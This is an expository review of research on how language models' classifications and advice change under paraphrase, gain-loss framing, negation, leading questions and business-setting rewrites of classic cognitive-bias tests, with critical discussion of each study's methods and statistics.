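Business cases often include tables, and the same row of data can appear as a list, as sentences or as a bare series of values. Zhang and colleagues rewrote each row in six ways that kept all its information, including two that only rearranged the columns. Depending on the model, 32% to 43% of classifications changed under at least one rewrite. Jev, Clef and Kev-27B, which had been steady when the options were reordered, were no more consistent across these rewrites than the ordinary language models.

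Scoring still affects some of the comparisons with ordinary models, because Zhang and colleagues count an unusable reply as a flip. When they replaced the option names with synonyms in a task about checking claims against a table, they counted 47.6% of GPT-6 Luna's verdicts as flips. But 43.7% of its replies were unusable, so most of these flips were not different verdicts. Unusable replies do not explain the decision models' flips.

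A decision model's probabilities are a useful warning of instability. Among the quarter of rows on which Jev was least confident, 78% of classifications changed under at least one rewrite of the table, compared with 0.9% in the most confident quarter. The probabilities were much worse at identifying errors. About two thirds of Jev's classifications stayed the same across all six rewrites, and roughly a third of those were wrong. Jev's average probability was 0.78 for these stable errors and 0.79 for stable correct answers.

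## Effects of logically equivalent frames

Unlike a plain paraphrase, a change of frame describes the same options by a different aspect of their outcomes, as in the earlier example of 200 people saved and 400 dying. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used that example in 1981, when they asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. Psychologists call this shift in choices a *framing effect*.

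Both programmes save 200 people on average, so either choice is defensible. The outcomes and their probabilities are the same under both descriptions, so the answers can be compared without knowing which programme is better. Each person saw only one description, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people (72% − 22% = 50%) would choose the certain option under one description and the gamble under the other.

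This argument fails if readers take the two descriptions to mean different things. Some may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 will die" as "at least 400", which makes the certain option better in the first version. The choice of frame can also convey information, as when a surgeon mentions the death rate rather than the survival rate to warn a patient. Tests of language models have the same problem, some much more than others.

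### Gains and losses

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven models 240 short cases about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one case, someone is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance of no positive outcome. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

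The answer differed between the two frames in 32.4% of comparisons. The rate ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. Direct reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%, so a company that counted only reversals would find almost no framing effect. In 92% of the changes, the loss frame moved the answer one step towards refusal, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no".

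Random variation between runs explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, two runs disagreed 7% of the time when they used the same frame and 34% of the time when they used different frames. Zhang, Cui and colleagues then tried stating both probabilities, which cut disagreement between frames to about 7%. However, this makes the gain and loss versions identical, so the drop does not show that the models became less sensitive to framing. When they kept the frames and told the models to work out both probabilities first, disagreement fell only to 23%.

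In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that 20 models choosing between risky options fell into two sharply different groups. Conversational models, which answer directly, were sensitive to gain and loss framing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were not, and came closer to maximising the expected payoff. However, two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each changed their advice in about a third of the startup-style comparisons, probably because those comparisons do not give the size of the gain or loss. A model that knows the payoffs can calculate an expected value, which is the same in both frames, but it cannot do this when told only of "a positive financial outcome".

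Extra information may not remove the framing effect when a model answers without reasoning. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models answering this way chose between a safe option and a gamble, described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. They could first open up to four of seven cards with further details. The framing effect remained in most of the models, and two kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points between the frames. Students who opened at most one card showed a 19-point gap, while those who opened more showed no clear gap. But the students chose how many cards to open, so the cards may not explain the difference.

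*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports some of the largest shifts, in an imaginary vote between options A and B. Anyone who votes A survives, while those who vote B die unless at least half of all people vote B. One wording begins with the individual and includes an explicit statement that choosing A means survival. The other describes outcomes for the group. If most people choose A, the B voters die, and if most choose B, everyone survives. Claude models chose B in 3 of 40 answers to the first wording and 39 of 40 to the second. Grok models shifted much less, from 14 of 40 to 21 of 40.

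Both versions lead to the same outcomes, except in an exact tie, which the second wording doesn't cover. But switching votes between them is weaker evidence of an error than switching in the disease problem, because a voter who cares about other people has to guess how they will vote. A wording that presents B as the way for everyone to survive gives that voter some reason to expect other readers to choose B. That expectation makes B less risky, so changing the vote could be sensible.

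### Affirmative and negated proposals

Elkins and Chun tested 23 models on 14 ethical dilemmas, including the robbery to pay for a daughter's surgery. Their Syntactic Variation Index measures the gap between the highest and lowest rates of support for an action across four wordings. The gap averaged 52 percentage points. It was zero for Gemini 3 Flash, 20 points for GPT-5.1, 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 100 for the small open model OLMo 3 7B.

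The table shows how often replies supported the action, averaged over the dilemmas:

| Proposal | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it | 25% | 31% | 29% |
| Do not do it | 40% | 27% | 80% |
| Reach the goal even if it means doing it | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| Do not reach the goal if it means doing it | 61% | 49% | 97% |

Elkins and Chun suggest that models react to the action and overlook the word "not". The small open models may simply tend to disagree with any proposal, since they disagreed with 71% of the proposals to act and 80% of the proposals not to act. A model that overlooked "not" would also give the same reply to both wordings, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, the answers are useless as advice because the same model opposes both acting and not acting.

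For commercial models, the result depends heavily on the last wording, which is not clearly equivalent to the others. Someone who does not approve of robbery can still reject "do not save the daughter if it means robbery" because it sounds like a proposal to let her die. Between the first two wordings alone, average support differs by 15 points for the US models and 4 points for the Chinese ones. Differences on single dilemmas can be larger, but these averages suggest that commercial models handle plain negation much better than the 52-point headline figure implies.

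Reasoning also reduced the gaps, though not always. The average gap for Grok 4.1 fell from 48 points without reasoning to 23 with it, while other model families improved less. The gaps were largest in dilemmas about business, finance and war, and close to zero in one about patient confidentiality.

### Assumptions built into the question

People often ask questions that suggest an answer. Kim and colleagues studied this with 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and robot control. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. Legal experts had labelled this a question about courts. Some versions of the prompt suggest that category ("Is this a courts question?") and others suggest a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"). The correct answer is yes to the first and no to the second, so the versions are not equivalent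 in the way the two disease problems are. But both answers depend on the same fact, so a model that knows the right category should answer both correctly.

In the multiple-choice format, the nine models picked the right category 55–62% of the time when the question was neutral. Naming the right category raised this to 70–90%, and naming a wrong one usually lowered it, to 48–62%. The effect was strongest in small models. Llama 3.1 8B was right 34% of the time when the question simply named a wrong category, compared with 61% for the 70B version.

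Adding a reason for the wrong category made little further difference, leaving Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at 39%. Its accuracy was much higher, 77%, when the only misleading part was a reason attached to the question. In the published example of this type, the question still names the right category, which may be why accuracy stayed high.

The changes in accuracy are better evidence of a framing effect than the finding that none of these models got every yes-or-no version right for even one case. Each case had about 63 such questions, so even a model that rarely made errors could fail most cases. The accuracy results come from open models of at most 70 billion parameters that had to answer without reasoning first, so they may not apply to current commercial models.

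### Timing, values and vividness

A case can also be retold so that different parts of it stand out. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a large test of this kind, called FRAGILE, from moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. They made three kinds of change. The first retells the case with a particular value in mind, such as security or freedom. The second describes the consequences of an option as immediate or distant. The third makes an option more vivid, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". They also measured how often ordinary paraphrases changed the decision. The table shows the flip rate for each kind of frame, with the flip rate for paraphrases in brackets:

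| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Timing | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase. *FRAGILE*, the conference version, reports an average flip rate of 28.6% in its abstract, but any rewording would produce much of that. The frames were also designed to push each model away from its original decision. The timing test, for example, attached immediate consequences to the option the model had rejected and distant ones to the option it had chosen. The flip rates therefore show how easily a one-sided description can overturn a decision, and accidental differences in wording would probably overturn fewer decisions.

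Some of the rewrites also change the facts. In one original case, sacrificing a child would stop a disaster that might end civilisation. The rewrite calls this "the one action that will prevent it", although the original never rules out other ways to stop the disaster. In another case, a proposal to spend money on a community's immediate needs becomes a proposal to spend it on "enduring needs". Both rewrites received full marks in the quality check.

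Changing the timing reversed 79% of Llama's decisions in medical triage, the highest flip rate, compared with 42% for paraphrases. These reversals are also the hardest to count as errors, because triage means treating the most urgent patient first. If one patient's description says the consequences will come right now and the other's says they will come in the long run, a model that switches to the patient with immediate consequences may be applying the correct rule to what it was told.

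### Choosing and pricing

Whether a question asks for a choice or a price can matter as much as how it describes the options. Suppose a small company has two sales leads. One has an 80% chance of producing a $300 job, and the other has a 20% chance of producing a $1,200 job. Both are worth $240 on average, so the company may reasonably prefer either. But if it prefers the first lead, it should not ask a lower price for that lead than for the second. Asking $200 for the first and $250 for the second would mean that it values the second more.

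In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern known as *preference reversal*. One explanation is that choosing draws attention to the probability of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the amount that could be won.

A 2026 experiment looked for the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. Its 25,920 calls used gambles with small payoffs, rather than real sales leads, and asked for the choice and for each of the two prices in separate conversations. Let c be the share of runs that choose the safer gamble, and v the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble gets the higher price, with ties counted as half. Then

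inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, its inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The first term covers cases where the model chooses the safer gamble but prices the riskier one higher, and the second covers cases where it chooses the riskier gamble but prices the safer one higher.

With each model at its lowest reasoning setting, inconsistency averaged 48.4%. At the highest setting it was 30.7%. Chance alone can produce figures like these, since a model that chose and priced at random would score 50%. But random answers would produce both kinds of inconsistency equally often, and the models mostly made the human error:

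| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |

The first term of the formula minus the second equals c − v, so the difference between the rows is the systematic part. At the lowest setting, the models chose the safer gamble 29 percentage points more often than they gave it the higher price. At the highest setting, the gap was still 20 points. Inconsistency was low when one gamble was clearly better, so the models could compare gambles in those cases.

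A company that used one of these models to both rank and price its leads could therefore get contradictory advice. Rewording the ranking question would not reveal the contradiction, because the model might choose the safer lead under every wording.

### Emotional stories in rule-based decisions

One set of results seems to contradict all of this. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026), who also tested negation, gave six models nine cases about grade appeals, loans and medical triage. Each case came with written rules that determined the answer. For example, a loan required a credit score of at least 680, so an applicant with 672 had to be refused. The prompt also contained either an emotional plea or a calm message of about the same length.

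The pleas changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.3 to +2.1. The whole interval lies within the 3-point margin that Chun and Elkins treat as negligible, which is evidence of equivalence for the six models together. The interval for each single model extends beyond 3 points, so the results don't establish equivalence for any one model. Stronger pleas had no larger effect than mild ones.

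Chun and Elkins describe the models as 110 to 300 times more resistant to framing than people, but they did not test people on these cases and took the human figures from earlier research on other tasks. The models also had considerable help, since the rules stated that hardship stories were inadmissible and the main prompts told the models to ignore inadmissible information. In a further test, three open models were given the hardship story labelled only as an applicant's statement, with no instruction about how to treat it. Approvals fell by 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

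Individual decisions were less stable than the average. Between 8% and 20% of decisions, depending on the model, differed between the emotional and the calm version. 373 refusals became approvals and 386 approvals became refusals, so the changes almost cancelled out on average, but an individual applicant could still lose a loan because of the wording. Chun and Elkins attribute the changes to chance. But they ran the models at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness, so the added text may have changed decisions in no consistent direction.

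The results also show that stable decisions can be wrong. To check that the models could change their decisions for good reasons, Chun and Elkins altered the facts so that the rules required a different outcome. The models got 84% of these cases right, whether the messages were emotional or calm.

### When frames change decisions

The two sets of results can both be true. An emotional plea adds irrelevant text but leaves the relevant facts, such as a credit score of 672, in the same words, so it is not a frame in the original sense. Gain and loss frames, negation and retellings change the words that describe the options. A model can handle a plea by ignoring the added text, but to give the same answer under different frames it has to recognise that two different descriptions mean the same thing.

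Differences between the models cannot be the main explanation, because some models were included in both kinds of test. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average gap of 71 points across the four wordings in the negation study, but emotional pleas changed its approval rate by only half a point. The negation score is the largest gap between four wordings, while the emotional-plea score is an average in which opposite changes cancel, but this would not alone account for such a large difference. Consistency under one kind of frame also does not imply consistency under another. Gemini 3 Flash never changed its position in the negation study, yet it changed its advice in 23% of the gain and loss comparisons.

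A more important factor seems to be whether something other than the wording settles the decision. The loan rules leave no room for judgment, and a reasoning model can calculate an answer when the payoffs are known. The startup case and the ethical dilemmas have neither such rules nor known payoffs, and many of the gambles in the pricing experiment had nearly equal expected values, so a calculation could not decide between them. In such cases, small differences in emphasis can change the choice. The legal and medical questions in Kim and colleagues' test have correct answers, but small models were often unsure of them and had no chance to reason.

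None of these studies tests this explanation directly. A direct test would put a real frame into a rule-based case. For example, a lender's rule might require at least a 95% chance of repayment, and the tester could describe the same applicant by the chance of repayment or the chance of default. If the explanation is right, capable models should make almost the same decisions under both descriptions, and framing effects should return once the tester removes the rule.

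## Eighteen bias tests moved into business settings

Paraphrases and frames change how a case is described. A company may also want to know whether a model still decides the same way when the whole case moves to a new setting, for example from a textbook exercise to a stockroom. Chen and colleagues studied this in a 2025 paper in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for 18 biases that psychologists had found in people.

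Every test came in three versions. The standard version stayed close to the original psychology experiment. The inventory version moved the problem to stocking or purchasing, and the operations version moved it to another part of a business, such as pricing or production. Chen and colleagues ran each question 30 times on each model, at temperature 1, and generally treated a difference as significant only if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. Both models were June 2023 versions, so the results don't measure current models.

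### A random sequence in three settings

One test asked for a random sequence:

| Version | Task |
|---|---|
| Standard | Toss a fair coin 50 times. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. |
| Inventory | A firm has a 50% chance each day of stocking 100 extra units of a product. Decide at random for the next 50 days. Write 1 for extra stock and 0 for none. |
| Operations | A firm has a 50% chance each day of putting a product on sale. Decide at random for the next 50 days. Write 1 for a sale and 0 for full price. |

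People who try this usually switch between heads and tails too often, because a long run of heads doesn't look random to them. Psychologists link this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other result more likely. Chen and colleagues measured it with the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each entry and the next. It is about 0 for a fair coin and −1 for a sequence that alternates every time. If ones and zeros are equally common, it also gives the share of entries that differ from the one before:

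share of switches = (1 − autocorrelation) / 2

The table shows the average autocorrelation for each model, with the implied share of switches in brackets:

| | Standard | Inventory | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.11 (55%) | −0.18 (59%) | −0.14 (57%) |
| GPT-4 | −0.34 (67%) | −0.42 (71%) | −0.39 (70%) |

In every setting, both models switched more often than a random sequence would, and GPT-4 was further from random than GPT-3.5. A customer who knew this could predict that GPT-4's sale calendar would show the opposite of today's entry tomorrow, and be right about 70% of the time. A retailer that compared the three settings with each other would find close agreement and no sign of a problem.

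### Other errors that appeared in every setting

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a rule and neglect evidence that could refute it. The test for it uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7, and the question is which cards to turn over to test the rule that vowels are always paired with even numbers. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is pointless, since the rule allows any letter there. In the original experiment, 12 of 18 people chose either E and 4 or E alone, and nobody chose E and 7.

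In the operations version, a warehouse manager must check that every area with perishable goods is temperature-controlled. The manager should inspect the area for perishable goods and the area without temperature control. A manager who makes the usual error inspects the temperature-controlled area instead of the uncontrolled one, and would miss any perishable goods stored without temperature control.

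Someone who turned over cards at random would make one of the two human errors 2 times in 15. Both models made them significantly more often in all three settings, and these errors were the most common response in five of the six combinations of model and setting. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 in each setting, although the difference was not significant in the warehouse setting. Live Science's *AI is just as overconfident and biased as humans can be* quotes the paper's statement that GPT-4 "always gave biased responses" on this task.

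In all three settings, GPT-4 also showed the *endowment effect*, the tendency to value something more once you own it. In the standard version, a raffle ticket costs $2 and has a 2.08% chance of winning $70. The ticket is worth 0.0208 × $70 = $1.46 on average, so someone who goes by expected value should refuse to buy it, and should sell it for $2 if they already have it. The inventory version replaces the ticket with the rights to a film script, and the operations version replaces it with an application for a government programme. Both multiply the dollar amounts by a thousand.

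GPT-4 advised keeping the item every time in all three settings. It almost never advised buying the ticket or the script, but it advised buying the application 73% of the time. The gap between keeping and buying, which measures the endowment effect, was therefore nearly 100 percentage points for the ticket and the script but 27 for the application. However, GPT-4 did worst by expected value where the gap was smallest. It was wrong in 87% of its answers on the application, compared with about half on the ticket and the script.

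GPT-3.5 was less predictable. It showed no endowment effect with the raffle ticket and a strong one with the application, which it kept in 80% of runs and never bought. The film script produced the opposite pattern, with 96% of the answers that stated a preference favouring buying it and 72% favouring keeping it.

The evidence for a third stable error, the conjunction fallacy, is weaker than it looks. People commit this fallacy when they rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone. In the standard example, people often consider Linda, a former student activist, more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In the inventory version, the models ranked eight statements about a factory known for sustainable methods. One statement was that the factory makes acid-washed denim, and another was that it makes acid-washed denim and uses only eco-friendly materials.

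Chen and colleagues found significantly more of these errors than chance would produce in five of the six combinations of model and setting. But they assumed that a random ranking has a one-third chance of containing the error. By their own definition, a ranking avoids the error only if it puts the combined statement below both of its parts, which happens in a third of random rankings. The chance rate is therefore two thirds, and some of the results might not be significant when compared with that rate.

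### Correct answers in every setting

The models did well when the problem called for a familiar calculation. In one test, a bus stops at exactly 2, 5 or 8 of the 10 stations on its route, and the task is to work out how many patterns of stops are possible. The answers are 45, 252 and 45. People's estimates fall as the number of stops rises, because patterns with many stops are harder to imagine. In the inventory version, the task is to count the ways to choose 2, 5 or 8 suppliers out of 10. The median answer was correct for both models in every version. GPT-4 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and there were fewer errors on both business versions than on the bus problem. GPT-4 also solved a problem about disease tests and its two business versions every time.

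Moving a problem into a business setting can accidentally change its difficulty. In the standard version of one puzzle, lily pads double in area every day and cover a lake after 48 days, and the question is when they covered half of it (day 47). In the inventory version, stock doubles every week and fills a warehouse in week 48, but the question is when the warehouse was a quarter full, which takes one more step to work out. GPT-3.5 usually solved the lake version but not the warehouse version, and the extra step may be the reason rather than the business setting.

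Chen and colleagues also found no strong evidence of the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing a project because of money already spent. In the standard version, an airline has nearly finished developing a plane when a rival launches a better one. In a comparison question, the airline has not yet started. Someone who ignores sunk costs should give the same advice in both cases, and the models mostly advised against investing in either. The only hint of the fallacy came from GPT-3.5 in the operations version, where it advised finishing a half-useless warehouse in 24% of runs but never advised starting one.

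But this steady advice may be wrong in the inventory version. A retailer has made 90% of an order of dresses when a competitor starts selling an almost identical dress at just above the retailer's cost per unit. Finishing and shipping the dresses will cost another $100,000. If the whole order costs $1 million and the dresses sell at the competitor's price, spending the last $100,000 brings in slightly more than $1 million. Selling about a tenth of the dresses would cover that $100,000. The other $900,000 is already spent whether or not the order is finished, so the retailer should probably finish it.

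In the comparison question, the $100,000 pays for making a new dress from scratch, and selling it at just above cost would earn very little. A sensible manager could therefore finish the first order and refuse to start the second, but this would count as the sunk cost fallacy under the test. The models avoided the fallacy, as the test defines it, by advising against both orders.

### Changes behind a stable label

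In other tests, the models' answers depended heavily on the setting. The table shows how GPT-4 responded in five of them:

| Test | Standard | Inventory | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options with unknown odds | avoided them | sought them | avoided them |
| Cutting a large or a small risk by the same amount | paid more to cut the small risk | paid more to cut the large risk | paid more to cut the large risk |
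| $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000 | certain $3,000 | certain $3,000 | gamble |
| Imagining later regret | changed the decision | no change | changed the decision |
| Showing gains and losses as percentages | opposite of the human shift | same as the human shift | no shift |

The first row includes the importer's choice between mangosteen, whose odds are known, and durian, whose odds are not. In the standard and operations versions, GPT-4 tended to prefer the options with known odds in both questions. In the fruit version, it tended to prefer unknown odds. Both patterns are irrational, so GPT-4 could be called biased about ambiguity in every setting, but the direction of the bias reversed in the fruit version. An importer who had tested GPT-4 on the standard version and corrected for its caution would have pushed it further toward the unknown odds it already favored.

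In the second row, GPT-4's preference reversed between the two settings. In the standard version, a player of Russian roulette can pay to remove one bullet from the gun. Each bullet removed lowers the risk of death by 1/6, but GPT-4 tended to pay more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three. In the inventory version, supplier X is late with a probability of 2/3 and supplier Y with a probability of 1/6, and the company can pay to cut either risk by 1/6. GPT-4 preferred to improve X, the less reliable supplier. Chen and colleagues count this as a bias too, in the opposite direction.

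However, the company cannot make its product unless both suppliers deliver. If their delays are independent, the chance that both are on time is

now: 1/3 × 5/6 = 28%
after improving X: 1/2 × 5/6 = 42%
after improving Y: 1/3 × 1 = 33%

Improving X adds 14 percentage points and improving Y adds 6, so GPT-4 was right to pay more for X. In the operations version, a factory can train one of its inexperienced repair technicians. Going from four inexperienced technicians to three lowers the risk of a long breakdown by the same amount as going from one to none, but GPT-4 again favoured reducing the larger risk. The matching answers in the two business settings would pass a consistency check, although only the first is well justified.

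In the third row, the gamble is worth $3,200 on average, so GPT-4 gave up expected profit in two settings and pursued it in the third. The fourth row comes from a test in which the reader imagines regretting a decision. In the operations version, a factory must decide whether to buy headsets now or wait for a better model. GPT-4 always advised waiting when the prompt described the regret of buying too early, and never advised it when the prompt described the regret of waiting too long. But when the decision was whether to place a rush order for stock, GPT-4 favoured placing the order whichever regret the prompt described.

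In the disease problem, GPT-3.5's choices changed the most between settings. It chose the certain option in 90% of runs when lives were at stake, 7% when the problem was about 600 units of stock, and 43% when it was about 600 units of factory output during a strike. Its choices did not differ significantly between the gain and loss frames in any setting. However, each frame had only 30 runs, so if one of the rates were 50%, the gap would have to be roughly 33 percentage points to be significant, and smaller framing effects could have gone unnoticed.

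Some of this could be sensible, since a firm may gamble with stock more readily than a government gambles with lives, but that doesn't explain the difference between stock and factory output. The strike version contains extra details, such as whether the firm relies on overtime or hires another manufacturer, which also change between its gain and loss frames. A company that tested only for gain and loss framing would have classed GPT-3.5 as unaffected and missed that the setting moved its choices by up to 83 points.

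### Why GPT-4 was more biased on some problems

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a clear mathematical solution, but more biased on problems about preferences, such as whether to sell a ticket or accept a risk.

One reason is that a model has to interpret a problem correctly before it can show a bias. The standard ambiguity test uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. GPT-3.5 often failed to account for the black and yellow balls always adding up to 60, so its answers followed no clear pattern. A ChatGPT version from January 2023 calculated that a bet on red or yellow would win every time, as if all 60 balls were yellow. GPT-4 interpreted the question correctly, and its answers showed a preference for known odds. In such cases, the weaker model's apparent lack of bias is partly a result of misreading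 the problem.

Chen and colleagues also suspect the training method, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. People may prefer advice that matches their own intuitions. The best evidence concerns overconfidence. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy fairly well before this training and exceeded it afterwards. Chen and colleagues' study includes no comparable before-and-after test for the endowment effect or attitudes to risk.

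Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a similar split in four families of models. One of their preference questions has two parts. In the first, someone who has received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. In the second, someone who has received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The final amounts are the same in both parts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first part and the gamble in the second.

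Answers to preference questions became more human and less rational as the models improved. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six such questions, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Answers to questions about beliefs, which test how a model judges probabilities and evidence, became more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues suggest that human feedback explains the first trend and that more data and computing power explain the second, but they did not test either explanation. With only six preference questions and ten belief questions, a change of one or two answers makes a large difference to the results.

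Models may also pick up biases from descriptions of human behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B the abstract of one of three research reviews on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The reviews estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models then accepted or rejected a series of bets. The stronger the loss aversion in the abstract, the more loss-averse their choices were, even when the text described loss aversion as a bias.

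This shows that a model can adopt a bias from a text that criticises that bias. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have interpreted the task as acting like the people in the review. The experiment also changed the prompt, not the training data, so it doesn't show how GPT-4 acquired its biases two years earlier.

The split between mathematics and preferences also fits the results only loosely. The four-card task and the random sequences have correct answers, yet GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on both. In an abstract for an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues described ChatGPT as accurate on explicitly mathematical problems and biased on complicated, ambiguous or implicit ones. That description fits better, since the formula is almost explicit in a question about choosing 5 suppliers out of 10, while the logic of the four-card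 task has to be inferred from a rule about vowels.

But making the logic explicit did not always help. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT ranked the statements about Linda as people typically do in all ten conversations. Chen and colleagues then asked it to imagine 100 people like her, of whom X are bank tellers and Y are feminist bank tellers. Y cannot be larger than X, but in eight of ten conversations ChatGPT answered that it could not tell how X and Y compared.

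### The case for optimism

Chen and colleagues tell managers that companies will gain most from GPT where established formulas exist. They recommend paying for the stronger model, particularly for problems with objective solutions. They also write that the high consistency between the standard, inventory and operations versions "provides optimism that LLMs can offer reliable support" when the details of a decision change.

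The results for GPT-4 support the first two lessons well. Chen and colleagues compared its answers with the correct ones and found that it solved the formula problems in all three settings. Its consistency was also useful evidence, because success on the bus-route problem carried over to the supplier version. If the model had merely memorised the answers to famous puzzles, it should have done worse on the new business versions.

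GPT-4's errors also carried over to the business settings. The bias in its coin tosses reappeared in its sale calendars, and its mistakes with the cards reappeared in the warehouse. Live Science reports that the study concluded these biases did not come only from memorised examples. Managers have good reason to run simple laboratory tests, because these can reveal biases that will also affect business decisions.

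For many preference problems, the answers were too inconsistent to support the third lesson. In GPT-4, the model that Chen and colleagues recommend, attitudes to unknown odds, certain profits and regret all changed with the setting. The study also used only one vignette per test in each setting, so it could not detect whether answers to two inventory problems might differ as much as answers to an inventory problem and a coin toss.

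Another team's results for the same two model versions suggest that prompts matter at least as much as settings. *A Warning for AI Biases at Work* (2024) covers six experiments, with 40,000 runs in total, in which the models first had to take the role of a research participant. In the framing experiment, GPT-3.5 chose the risky option in 85% of runs, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it chose the certain option in 90% of runs on the standard disease problem. On the Linda problem, GPT-3.5 gave the biased answer in 8.5% of runs and GPT-4 in 98.7%, whereas Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models on their version. Both teams tested for the same biases, though their exact questions may also have differed.

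That team reached nearly the opposite conclusion about consistency. In all six experiments, GPT-4's answers varied much less than GPT-3.5's but were still biased, at least under some conditions. GPT-3.5's answers were biased in four. The researchers warn that people can trust a wrong answer more when a model gives it consistently, and that relying on consistency to avoid bias may not work.

Chen's team has been more cautious in public than in the paper's third lesson. In *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the researchers recommend regular audits of decisions made with AI. One of them, Tracy Jenkin, advises managers to regularly evaluate models on their own use cases. Some answers seem to have changed even between the January and June 2023 versions. In the disease problem, the January version chose the certain option in seven of ten conversations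 under the gain frame and three of ten under the loss frame, while the June version of GPT-3.5 mostly chose it under both. Ten conversations per frame are too few to be sure of the difference.

### Tests of newer models

Later studies cover more models but use different tests, so they cannot show directly whether the 2023 results still hold. The largest, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), covers 45 models, eight biases and more than 2.8 million responses. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites a range of 18 to 57% for the share of that study's responses that fitted a bias.

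Kraishan's own experiment is closer to management. It used 30 short cases, five for each of six biases, and seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each case had a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature, such as a reminder of an earlier commitment. The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 points, and Kraishan calculated

bias score = direction × (average with the feature − average without it) / (number of scale points − 1)

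where the direction is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. A model that moved from 4 to 7 on an 11-point scale, in the direction people usually move, would score 0.3.

Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, clearly shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. It was not among the 18 biases in the 2023 tests. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment leaned the other way in all seven models, but with five cases per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. For escalation of commitment, which is closely related to the sunk cost fallacy, the reversal means that the models tended to become less willing to continue a project after an earlier commitment. If that commitment is irrelevant to the decision, becoming less willing is no more rational than becoming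 more willing.

Regardless of direction, the reasoning models' answers shifted by about 0.03 of the scale more than those of the matching models without reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. Some models ignored the limits they were given, so Kraishan also counted how much text each model produced while reasoning. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts.

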